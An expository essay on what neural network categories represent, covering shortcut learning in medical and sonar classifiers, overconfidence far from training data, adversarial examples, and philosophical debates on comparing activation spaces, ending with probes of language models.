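A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label names. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a network that learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars and moons appear in different places. The network does well on similar pictures, but its accuracy falls to that of random guessing when location no longer matches shape, because it learned to classify by location. Classifying by shape would also have fit the training pictures, so the pictures alone could not show which rule the network's builders wanted.

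Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The share labeled pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in the Indiana network. The researchers trained a network on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH, then tested it on new images from all three systems.

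They measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | 0.931 |
| Network | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Network | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Network | Indiana | 0.815 |
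| Ranking by hospital alone | Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | 0.861 |

The last row describes a method that ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. So in 73% of pairs, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and the method ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half a correct ranking. The total is about 0.86.

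The network could have used the same information, because Zech and colleagues trained other networks to recognize the hospital from the image, and these were right more than 99.9% of the time for both Mount Sinai and NIH. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and divided each group into training and test patients. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospitals it was trained on. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network's score rose on test images from the two hospitals combined, but not on images from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the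 researchers changed only the rates.

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 could have other causes. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its score is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. People also labeled the Indiana images, while software labeled most of the others. The network did respond to more than an image's hospital, since it scored above 0.7 within each one. Some of that performance could come from another shortcut, because networks could also detect which department an image came from.

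In 2026, Dawood, Branson and Tejpar found similar problems in networks that predict molecular markers of cancer from microscope images. They used more than 8,000 samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology*. Some markers tend to occur together, so a network can predict one of them from the visible effects of another. The networks' accuracy varied substantially with the status of these related markers. For several markers, the networks added only modestly to what a pathologist can already infer from routine features such as the tumor's grade. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such networks cannot yet replace molecular tests, though the networks can help decide which patients to test first.

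*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a paper on medical imaging with light and ultrasound, provides the closest parallel to the sonar recordings. It examines shortcuts that arise from differences between two devices, and warns that a single device can cause the same problem. Sensors wear out and software changes, so if researchers scan all the patients in one period and all the healthy people in another, a network can classify the images by when they were made. The same could happen with sonar if an experimenter recorded one object's echoes before the other's. Each public sonar record contains only 60 numbers and a label, so nobody can check this from the data alone.

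Using similar sources does not reliably prevent shortcuts. The networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers expected fewer shortcuts in a collection from a single region, but networks trained on one also did poorly on outside images.

Researchers can look for a shortcut before collecting new data. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* (Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi, 2026) compares two networks, one trained without any images from a particular hospital and the other trained with images from that hospital for only some of the categories. If the second network uses the hospital as a shortcut, it will tend to link the hospital with those categories and so behave differently from the first. This method requires knowing which shortcut to look for.

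An experimenter can also remove the evidence the network is supposed to use. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models that answer questions about images can succeed on some tests without the images. With sonar, an experimenter could train a network on only the sound recorded just before each echo arrives. If the network could still tell "mine" from "rock", the recordings would contain a shortcut.

### Forced choice and confidence far from the data

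The sonar network has only two outputs, so it must classify even a whale or a shipwreck as a mine or a rock. This makes the tests with new objects harder to interpret. If the network classifies an anchor as a mine, the anchor's echo may share a feature with the cylinder's, or it may be unlike the echoes of both training objects and still fall on the mine side of the boundary.

An input can produce a high mine output without resembling any training example. In the two-input example, (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (5, −4) have the same sum, so the mine output is 0.993 for all three, although (5, −4) is far outside the square of valid inputs. The three points lie on one line, and the output stays the same everywhere along it, however far the input is from any training example.

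In networks with ReLUs, confidence usually grows with distance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks that turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. If fₖ(x) is the weighted sum at output k, the network's confidence in category k is

e^(fₖ(x)) / [e^(f₁(x)) + e^(f₂(x)) + … + e^(f_K(x))]

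where K is the number of categories. Within each linear region, every output has its own list of slopes. The theorem requires that no two outputs have identical slopes in any linear region. Then, for almost any input x and any small number ε > 0, there is a multiple αx, with α > 0, at which the network's confidence in some category is at least 1 − ε. As α continues to grow, the confidence approaches 1.

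This happens because a network has only finitely many linear regions, so a straight ray from the origin eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, every output changes at a constant rate along the ray. The output that rises fastest eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin, which softmax turns into a confidence close to 1.

The ReLU version of the two-input example behaves this way. With two outputs, the softmax confidence in "mine" is σ(D). At (5, −4), D is 0.4, so the network classifies the input as "mine" with a confidence of only 0.60. At (50, −40), ten times as far out, D is −8.6, and the confidence in "rock" is 0.9998. The theorem covers "almost any input" because there are exceptions, such as the ray through (1, −1), where the inputs always sum to zero and the confidence in "rock" stays at 0.65.

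Hein and colleagues consider the condition on slopes very weak and expect ordinary trained networks to meet it. A more important limit is that the theorem requires inputs of unlimited size. Image pixels and the 60 sonar numbers lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. It also does not cover the 1988 network's sigmoid hidden units, whose responses cannot exceed 1. That limits how large D can become, so confidence far from the data levels off instead of approaching 1, though it can level off at a high value, as the two-input example shows.

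Other kinds of network lose confidence with distance. A radial basis function network calculates each output as a sum of terms of the form

αₖₗ · e^(−γ|x − xₗ|²)

where xₗ is a training example, αₖₗ is a weight and γ controls how quickly the term shrinks with distance. Far from every training example, all the terms are close to zero, so the outputs are nearly equal and each category's confidence approaches 1/K. But choosing the larger output still gives an answer there, so low confidence only helps if something is done with it.

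### What adversarial inputs show

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, to change a network's answer. In ordinary image classifiers, the boundary is so close to most photographs that the change can be invisible. Small changes to many inputs can add up. If D rises by 1 for each unit increase in any of 60 inputs, raising every input by 0.02 raises D by 1.2.

Suppose such a change makes the sonar network classify a rock echo as a mine. The boundary may be defective, passing close to the echo for no good reason, perhaps because no nearby training example constrained its position. Or the change may have added a pattern that really is more common in the cylinder's echoes, though no listener would notice it.

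Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue for the second explanation. Such patterns, which they call non-robust features, predict the category well, but a small change can remove or reverse them. In one experiment, they made tiny alterations to images so that a network put them in a different category, and then labeled the images with that category. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet new networks trained on these images could classify unaltered ones. The alterations must therefore have contained information about the real categories.

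This shows that some adversarial changes use real patterns in the data, but it doesn't show how useful those patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these patterns were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should also be able to learn good representations from them alone. It concludes that they are less useful than ordinary features.

The patterns may also be less strange than they seem. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some non-robust features are entangled with features that people recognize, while others are unrelated artifacts of the data set. Such an artifact is a shortcut, and one in the sonar data would support the view that the category is a feature of the recordings.

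Both explanations can be right about different inputs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial inputs that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. To test for this difference in the sonar network, an experimenter could train one design from ten random starts, as Gorman and Sejnowski did with each of theirs, then alter an echo to fool one of the ten networks and try it on the other nine. If it fools most of them, the change probably uses a pattern in the training echoes, but if it fools only the first, a blind spot is more likely. The test is not conclusive, since networks with the same design might share a defect.

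A feature can be a real predictor of "cylinder" in these 208 echoes and still may have nothing to do with mines. Adversarial inputs are good evidence that a network's category differs from the human category with the same name. If altering an input changes the network's classification but a person would still classify it as a rock, the person is evidently using different features.

### Letting a network decline to answer

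The simplest way to avoid a forced choice is to add an output for everything else. Shizumura, Au and colleagues did this in *Real-time sonar classification of proud and buried targets using dolphinlike echolocation signals* (1997), using a sonar on a remotely operated vehicle. The system had categories for a cast-iron pot, a stainless steel sphere, and four miscellaneous objects, including a glass jar, a concrete tile and coral rock. Some objects lay on the sea floor and others were under sediment. The system correctly classified 74% of the test echoes from the pot, 97% from the sphere and 88% from the miscellaneous objects.

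The miscellaneous category is still only a region that the network learned from four objects, so an echo from a whale might fall outside it. Training on a larger and more varied collection of other objects makes the echo more likely to fall inside, but new surroundings can still cause errors.

*Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) measured how well such a category works at a new location. The networks sorted sonar images of the sea floor into targets and everything else. The images came from three locations, and each network trained on two and was tested on the third. All the networks in the main comparison classified their training images almost perfectly.

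At the new location, the best network had an average precision of 89.5%, while two small designs from earlier research scored 55% and 57%. Average precision measures how consistently a network ranks targets above other objects, and a random ranking would score about 19% here. The networks had learned different categories even though they classified nearly all the training images the same way. Much of the improvement came from the training method. The best network's design scored 53% when trained from random weights, 71% when first trained on ordinary photographs, and 89.5% when the researchers also varied the training images and limited overfitting. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because Moore and colleagues chose some settings using results from the test locations.

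With a rejection threshold, the network answers only if its largest output exceeds a set value, such as 0.9, so it needs no new category. In the two-input example, this would reject about 11% of the square, all of it close to the boundary, but it would accept (5, −4) as a mine. Hein and colleagues point out that a threshold cannot reject the confident answers in their theorem. Dividing all the weighted sums by a constant before applying softmax, a common way to make a network less confident, does not solve this either, because the network still reaches the same high confidence farther out.

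For the 1988 network, the threshold would also be hard to set. Training ignored errors below 0.2, so an echo the network had learned correctly could have an output of only 0.8, and a threshold of 0.9 might reject many correct answers.

Training can make confidence thresholds more useful. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and penalized the network for being confident about them. The network was still very confident about some images close to the noise, so they searched around each noise image for the point where the network was most confident and penalized its confidence there instead. This reduced confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated collections, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the final step, which is to reject any input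 whose confidence falls below a threshold. The protection depends on what the training covers, though, and an oil drum's echo may resemble the cylinder's much more than it resembles noise.

A separate detector can instead check whether an input is similar to the training data, regardless of the network's answer. For example, it could measure the distance to the nearest training example and reject anything too far away. It would easily reject (5, −4), which is 5.7 from the nearest point in the square. More elaborate detectors estimate how probable an input is, but Hein and colleagues cite findings that these can also assign high probabilities to inputs from outside the training categories.

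Distance is an especially unreliable guide for sonar. DeLong and colleagues note that echoes from one object at different angles can differ more than echoes from different objects. A detector strict enough to reject an oil drum might therefore also reject the original cylinder at an unfamiliar angle. A more lenient detector would accept the cylinder but might also accept a second rock whose echoes are close to the cylinder's, and the network would then classify that rock as a mine.

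## Comparing two networks and asking what their categories mean

Gorman and Sejnowski trained each design from ten random starts, so for each hidden layer size they had several networks with different weights and similar accuracy. Each network has a category labeled "mine", but it is not obvious that they all have the same category, or what having the same category would mean.

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function, so a difference in weights does not show that they categorize inputs differently. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the order of the weights but not the outputs. We can also flip a unit by reversing the sign of its bias and of every weight into and out of it. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), adjusting the output biases then keeps the outputs the same. With 12 hidden units there are 12! possible orders and 2¹² combinations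 of flips, which gives about 2 trillion weight settings that compute exactly the same function.

### Three kinds of agreement

Two networks might give the same answers to all 208 echoes. This is easy to check but proves little about the rest of the input cube. A hidden unit that switches on only in a corner with no echoes can change the answers there without changing the answer to any echo.

A stricter test is whether the networks have the same decision regions, so that they also agree about inputs nobody has recorded. An experimenter can estimate this by having both networks classify many new points. The result depends on how the points are chosen, and networks can agree often just by chance. If each network classifies 90% of random points as mines, two unrelated networks will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them.

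The networks might also arrange the echoes the same way in activation space, with the same echoes close together and the same ones far apart. Networks can have the same regions but different arrangements. For example, the sigmoid and ReLU versions of the two-input network both classify the band from s = 0.6 to s = 1.4 as mine. In the sigmoid version, the hidden point for the mine (0.5, 0.5) is about equally far from the points for the rocks (0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.9), at distances of 0.98 and 1.00. If the ReLU version computes s in one hidden unit and max(0, s − 1) in another, those distances are 0.60 and 1.13.

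Two networks can also arrange their hidden points identically but assign different regions to mines and rocks. If we copy a sonar network and reverse the signs of all the copy's output weights and output biases, the hidden points don't move, but the copy gives the opposite answer to every echo.

### The objection to comparing positions

Churchland's early view was that two networks share a concept when their points for it have the same position in activation space. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, notes that this view assumes each axis of the space stands for a property. A point's position along an axis shows how much of that property the input has. In Churchland's example of colour vision, each axis stands for a range of wavelengths.

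The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore attacked this view in their 1992 book *Holism*. Two points can have the same position only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same properties. Churchland was therefore explaining sameness of meaning for concepts by assuming sameness of meaning for axes. For example, the mine prototype is a list of 12 numbers in a sonar network with 12 hidden units, but a list of 6 in one with 6. Even if both networks have 12 hidden units, there is no reason to think the fourth unit in one corresponds to the fourth in the other.

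Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, split the objection into three problems, one of which is the choice of axes. We can place an apple in a space of colours, as something red, but we can equally place red in a space of fruits, as the colour of apples. Churchland gives no reason to prefer one space to the other.

Another problem is explaining what gives an axis its meaning. If an axis gets its meaning from its relations to concepts, and concepts get theirs from their positions on the axes, the explanation is circular. A causal connection could avoid this circularity, since an axis might stand for redness because red things affect it. But then the concept of a dog could stand for dogs simply because dogs cause it, and its position in a space would not be needed to explain its meaning.

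The remaining problem is that people know different things. One person thinks of Nebraska as a place about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has an axis that the second person's lacks, and Churchland's theory doesn't determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are as a result.

### Comparing distances instead

Laakso and Cottrell proposed comparing the distances between points instead of the points themselves in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), and published a longer version in 2000. With this method, the two spaces don't need the same axes, or even the same number of axes. Laakso and Cottrell accept that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to other representations, but they think we can find out whether two spaces contain the same relations.

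Suppose two networks, one with two hidden units and one with three, receive the same two mine echoes, A and B, and rock echo, C.

| | Two-unit layer | Three-unit layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mine echo A | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9, 0.8) |
| Mine echo B | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7, 0.6) |
| Rock echo C | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) |
| Distance from A to B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Distance from A to C | 1.00 | 0.90 |
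| Distance from B to C | 0.89 | 0.65 |

We can't compare (0.9, 0.1) with (0.2, 0.9, 0.8), but we can compare 0.20 with 0.30. Let d stand for the distances in the first layer and e for those in the second, with averages d̄ and ē. The correlation is

r = Σ(d − d̄)(e − ē) / √[Σ(d − d̄)² · Σ(e − ē)²]

Here the correlation r is 0.249 / √(0.378 × 0.182), or about 0.95. With only three pairs, unrelated numbers often give a high correlation. If the distances were independent draws from a normal distribution, r would be at least this high about one time in ten. All 208 sonar echoes would give 21,528 distances to compare.

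Shuffling or flipping the hidden units does not change any distance, so the 2 trillion equivalent versions of a 12-unit sonar network would all correlate perfectly with one another, as they should. Correlation also ignores overall size, so two networks still match if the points in one are all twice as far apart as in the other.

Two sets of distances can correlate perfectly even when they form different shapes. Adding 1 to every distance in the two-unit layer would give 1.20, 2.00 and 1.89, which correlate perfectly with the original 0.20, 1.00 and 0.89. But in the original triangle C is five times as far from A as B is, and in the new one it is less than twice as far.

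### The colour experiment

Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample had light readings at 61 wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres. The first experiment kept 12 of these readings and encoded them in different ways, as if for species with different sense organs. The "real" encoding scaled each reading to a number between 0 and 1. The binary encoding represented each reading as eight binary digits, which made 96 inputs, and the Gaussian encoding spread each reading over five inputs.

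A fourth encoding, called sequential, gave the network only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one input for each digit. It included no light readings, but the sample's place was still informative because the list was in order of colour.

For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units from different random starts. In the second experiment, they varied the hidden layer from one to ten units and used only two encodings, one with all 61 readings and one similar to the sequential encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

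| Hidden-layer distances compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different random starts (first experiment) | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian encodings with one another (first experiment) | above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units (second experiment) | 0.93 on average |
| Light readings with sequential encoding (second experiment) | about 0.3 |
| Hidden layer with its own inputs (second experiment) | 0.23 for light readings, 0.33 for sequential |

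The low correlations in the last row show that the hidden layers did not just copy the arrangement of the inputs. The high correlations between hidden layers of different sizes are the strongest result, because the axes of such layers cannot be matched one to one.

The evidence about different sense organs is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs had almost the same distances before training, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential encoding was really different, and networks using it agreed much less with the others. Laakso and Cottrell think their correlation with the other networks was even lower in the second experiment than in the first most likely because training was shorter. If so, longer training might bring such networks closer together, but the experiment does not show that it would.

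### Churchland's reply and the rejoinder

Churchland adopted the method in a 1998 article. Shea (2003) quotes Churchland's new position in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*. In this view, the axes no longer have any meaning of their own, and a point's content depends on its position relative to the other points that have content and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

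One of Churchland's illustrations is a pair of imaginary networks that recognize faces from four families. Each network has a prototype for each family, and lines between the four prototypes form a solid. The networks have the same concepts if we can move, rotate or mirror one solid so that it coincides with the other. As Townsend reports, Churchland also gave a formula for partial matches:

similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

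AB is the distance between two prototypes in one network, and A′B′ is the corresponding distance in the other. Unlike correlation, the similarity measure depends on size, so two solids of the same shape have a similarity of only 0.67 if one is twice as large as the other.

We learn almost nothing about the sonar networks by comparing their prototypes. Each network has only two, so the "solid" they form is a single line. Once we allow for differences in scale, any two sonar networks match perfectly, even if one has learned to tell cylinders from rocks and the other has memorized arbitrary labels. A useful comparison would have to include the distances between individual echoes.

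Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had answered a different question. The axes of activation space correspond to neurons or hidden units, while those of a semantic space correspond to properties such as hardness or weight. Comparing distances might show that two brains with different numbers of neurons are in similar states, but Churchland gives no argument that those states would then have similar meanings.

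They illustrate the gap with two people's concepts of a rock. One person thinks of rocks only in terms of hardness, colour and weight. The other agrees on all three but also has a dimension for how animate things are, and believes rocks are livelier than turtles. The first person's space fits unchanged inside the second's, yet the two concepts of a rock do not seem very similar.

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of meaning could replace sameness of meaning, even if it could be measured. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his condition is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. Things are always similar in some respect, so it matters which respect is being compared. A landscape with a tiger in it may look very much like one without a tiger, even though the difference is important.

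Shea answers part of this criticism. He thinks Fodor and Lepore still treat each hidden unit as an axis with its own meaning, so that adding a unit must change what the network can represent. He holds that clusters of hidden points carry the content instead, and that networks with different numbers of units can form the same clusters. He regards a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as sufficient for two networks to have the same contents, provided they learned the same task from the same samples. He does not regard a high score as necessary, because clusters could have the same contents in a different arrangement.

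Shea's condition about the samples matters because the arrangement alone does not determine what the points represent. The sonar network's training targets are the same whatever anyone calls the outputs. A network trained to detect "mines" and one trained from the same random start to detect "metal objects" would therefore have identical weights. If "mine" and "metal object" are different categories, comparing the two networks' activation spaces could not reveal the difference.

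*A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (Calvo Garzon, 1999) makes a similar point about language. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that nothing a speaker does can settle whether a foreign word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Calvo Garzon imagines one network trained on sentences such as "There is a white rabbit" and another on sentences such as "There is a white 99% undetached rabbit part". He expects their arrangements to match perfectly, because "white" has the same relation to the nouns in both. Matching distances would then not settle which translation is correct. The identical sonar networks show that this problem also arises outside the thought experiment.

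He also points out that Fodor and Lepore were asking what makes it true that two networks have the same concepts, not how we can tell whether they do. We can use a measurement to tell only if we already have some answer to Fodor and Lepore's question. *Holism* also raises a problem about people's different histories, and *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Laakso and Cottrell's results cannot solve it.

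### Whether separately trained networks converge

The colour networks suggest that networks trained on the same task usually arrive at similar arrangements. Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader claim in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains it, networks become more alike as they grow, even if some process images and others text, which suggests they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

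Measured similarity tends to rise with capability in vision and language models, but part of the rise comes from how researchers measure it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), raw scores can rise because the models are larger or because researchers combine scores across many layers. For example, if researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, models with more layers have more chances of a high score. Correcting for such effects makes the apparent convergence much weaker on several global measures, which reduce the relations among all the inputs to one number.

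Two networks can also have similarities that a single number doesn't show. Townsend repeated Laakso and Cottrell's colour experiments with similar results, then trained networks to recognize people from photographs. One collection, CAFE, had 8 photographs of each of 10 people, and the other, from Yale, had 11 of each of 15. The networks correctly identified nearly all the training photographs and 91 to 99% of the test photographs. Townsend then correlated three sets of distances: between all the photographs, between the average points for each person, and between photographs of the same person.

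| Distances compared | CAFE, 80 hidden units | Yale, 80 hidden units | CAFE, 5 to 25 hidden units | Yale, 5 to 25 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Average points for each person | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Photographs of the same person | 0.66 | 0.87 | under 0.1 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks are quite similar by the original measure. But they differ almost completely in which people they place close together, and they have little in common in how they arrange the photographs of one person. The high overall score must come mainly from every network doing what training required, which is putting photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people farther apart.

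The sonar networks could produce the same illusion. Almost exactly half of the 21,528 distances are between echoes from the same object, and half are between a cylinder echo and a rock echo. Suppose that distances between the two categories are longer by g on average, that the remaining variation has a standard deviation of s, and that this remaining variation is unrelated in the two networks. The correlation is then

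r = g² / (g² + 4s²)

If g is four times s, the correlation is 0.8, even though the networks share only the labels. A fairer comparison would correlate the distances within each category separately.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare a network with a brain, because nobody knows which unit should correspond to which recording channel. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a solution much like Laakso and Cottrell's. They measure how much each system's responses to the same stimuli differ from one another, then compare those differences between the two systems. But Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that this method can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how a system works. For example, if every cylinder echo contained both a metallic ring and a faint hum from the equipment, a network that detected the ring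 and one that detected the hum could arrange the echoes in much the same way.

Networks with similar representations do not necessarily behave similarly. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. It reports that models can agree in their representations and still disagree in their reasoning. It also points out that the evidence for convergence comes almost entirely from scores that are averaged over whole data sets and do not measure how the models use their representations.

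This is a serious gap for anyone interested in decision regions, because those scores do not measure where the boundaries are. There is some indirect evidence that networks partly share boundaries. Newly trained networks also learned useful information from the alterations that Ilyas and colleagues made to fool one image classifier, so the first network's boundary near those photographs was not entirely unique to it. But this evidence concerns only small changes to photographs, and does not show whether separately trained networks agree about inputs far from any training example.

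### What the sonar network's "mine" output represents

Even if ten sonar networks had the same regions in the same arrangement, the name given to their category could still be wrong. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what gives a representation its content. Something that could never be wrong would hardly be a representation, so a useful test of each account is what it implies when the sonar network classifies an oil drum as a mine.

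**Structural resemblance** is the view that hidden points represent things whose relations match the relations between the points. Townsend defends this view and attributes it to the philosophers O'Brien and Opie as well as to Churchland. Its main attraction is that it connects what the points represent with how the network works. The output layer responds to the positions of the hidden points, so if their arrangement matches the relations between things in the world, that match helps explain the network's success. Townsend's colour networks support this view, since their arrangements matched human judgments of colour.

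The sonar network has much less structure to match, because there is only one distance between its two prototypes. The arrangement within each category might reflect the aspect angle, but that would be true of any object. So resemblance gives no reason to say that the category is mines, or that the answer "mine" for an oil drum is an error. Townsend's smaller face networks raise a more general doubt. They recognized the same people with almost unrelated arrangements, so either they represented different things or their categories did not get their content from the arrangement.

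The network's output might represent whatever reliably causes it. This ties the category to the world outside the network, and an experimenter can investigate it by recording echoes from new objects. But if oil drums reliably cause the answer "mine", then the output represents oil drums too, and answering "mine" to an oil drum is not an error.

Shea considers two ways to repair this account. The first counts only the properties of the samples used in training. If the category is "this cylinder", responding to an oil drum is then an error, but so is responding to a real mine, since the network never trained on one. The second uses Fodor's idea that mistaken connections depend on the correct one. For example, horses seen on a dark night cause the thought "cow" only because cows do, but cows don't cause it because horses do. In the sonar network, any response to mines depends on the earlier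 response to the metal cylinder, so Fodor's theory also implies that the category is the cylinder. Shea objects that this dependence exists only because somebody chose the training samples, so the account still relies partly on human intentions.

Training could give the sonar network's outputs a function, since it adjusted the weights until the answers matched the targets. Similarly, hearts exist because they pump blood, so a heart that fails to pump blood is still supposed to pump it. This account explains error best, because an output can fail to do what it is supposed to do.

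The rival readings of the label "mine" all fit the training echoes about equally well, so the network's training history alone does not settle which function it has. For example, "mine" is the right answer for an oil drum if the network's function is to respond to metal, but the wrong answer if its function is to respond to mines.

**The user's interpretation.** The outputs might represent a mine and a rock because that is how people use them. Shea thinks the outputs of such networks clearly get their content from the intentions of the person who trains them. Of the four accounts, only this one can distinguish the two identical networks, one trained to find "mines" and the other to find "metal objects". It also gives a simple answer about the oil drum. Grouping it with the mines is an error for somebody looking for mines and correct for somebody looking for metal.

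The drawback is that content no longer explains anything about the network. If its builders renamed the output "submarine", the network would respond to every echo exactly as before.

The causal and user-based accounts are more useful together than separately, because the user's purpose determines which answers are errors and the network's actual responses determine how often they occur.

Shea combines several of these ideas to interpret the hidden layer. On his account, a cluster of hidden points represents a property that its samples share, that samples in other clusters lack, and that is relevant to the property the output represents. In NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds, the hidden points separate into vowels and consonants, although nobody trained the network to make that distinction. A cluster in the sonar network might similarly represent "echo from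 the flat end of the cylinder", if that is what its echoes have in common. A new echo without that property could still fall into the cluster, so the hidden layer could be wrong about an echo even when the output was right.

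## Finding categories inside language models

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, and each is an output category in the same sense as "mine" and "rock". The most probable next token depends only on the context (the text so far), so a language model divides all possible contexts into regions according to their most probable next token. Software often picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, but this doesn't change the regions.

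One echo can change smoothly into another, but a context is a list of whole tokens. No text lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so there may be no text at which two tokens tie exactly. But the model turns each token into a list of numbers, which can change smoothly. Most work on language models therefore looks for boundaries in activation space.

Nearly all of these models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer holds a list of numbers (896 in the small model Qwen2-0.5B). Every layer adds two updates to this list. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block passes the position's own numbers through a layer of hidden units much like the sonar network's. Researchers call the running total of these updates and the initial list the residual stream.

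A bigger difference from the sonar network is that the categories people care about are rarely the model's outputs. People want to know whether a model distinguishes false statements from true ones, or harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model outputs next tokens, and it may well continue a true sentence and a false one with the same token. Investigators have to look for such categories in the activations, and they may not exist there.

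### Tokens as regions

The last step of a language model works like the sonar network's output layer. If h is the final activation, token j gets the weighted sum Wⱼ·h + bⱼ, and the largest sum wins. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe this as a contest between prototypes with handicaps. The winning token is the one with the smallest value of

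|h − cⱼ|² − νⱼ, where cⱼ = Wⱼ/2 and νⱼ = bⱼ + |Wⱼ|²/4

Expanding the square gives |h|² − Wⱼ·h − bⱼ. As with two prototypes, |h|² cancels, so the expression is smallest for the token with the largest weighted sum. Each token has one convex cell around or near its center cⱼ. With two categories, we can always choose prototypes that make the handicaps νⱼ equal, but with 100,000 categories this is generally impossible.

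A token can also have no cell. Many models have no biases. In such a model, if a token's weights are the average of several other tokens' weights, its sum is always the average of their sums, so it can never be the largest.

One token's center can lie in another token's cell. Ma and Wolfinger take this as a sign that the second word's meaning includes the first's, as "animal" includes "dog". Their theorem places the first word's whole cell inside the second's, which can't be right because the cells don't overlap, but the test on centers can still be useful. It identified hierarchical relations with 73% accuracy for animal words in the model Phi-2, compared with 51% for a random baseline. For words about cognition in the smaller Pythia-70M, it scored 45%, below the baseline.

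They define a broader category as a union of cells, so "pet" consists of the cells for "dog", "cat", "bird" and so on. This definition suits categories that are sets of words. For other categories, investigators use one of the methods in the table.

| Method | What determines the categories | Assumed shape of a category |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The investigator's labels | One side of a flat surface |
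| Direction or sparse feature | Paired examples, or an automatic search | A direction that an activation can follow to any degree |
| Stable region | How strongly the output reacts to small changes | An area with a calm interior and steep edges |
| Polytope lens | Which hidden units are on | A group of neighboring linear regions |

### Probes, and what their success shows

To build a probe, an investigator collects two groups of texts, such as true and false statements, runs the model on them and records the activations at one layer. The investigator then trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups of activations and tests it on new texts. Most probes are linear, so they assign a text to one category when w·h + b is positive and to the other when it is negative.

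A probe's accuracy on its training texts means very little. By Cover's formula, a flat surface in 896 dimensions can separate up to 897 points in general position however they are labeled, even at random. Accuracy on new texts is better evidence, because a probe trained on random labels has no pattern to generalize.

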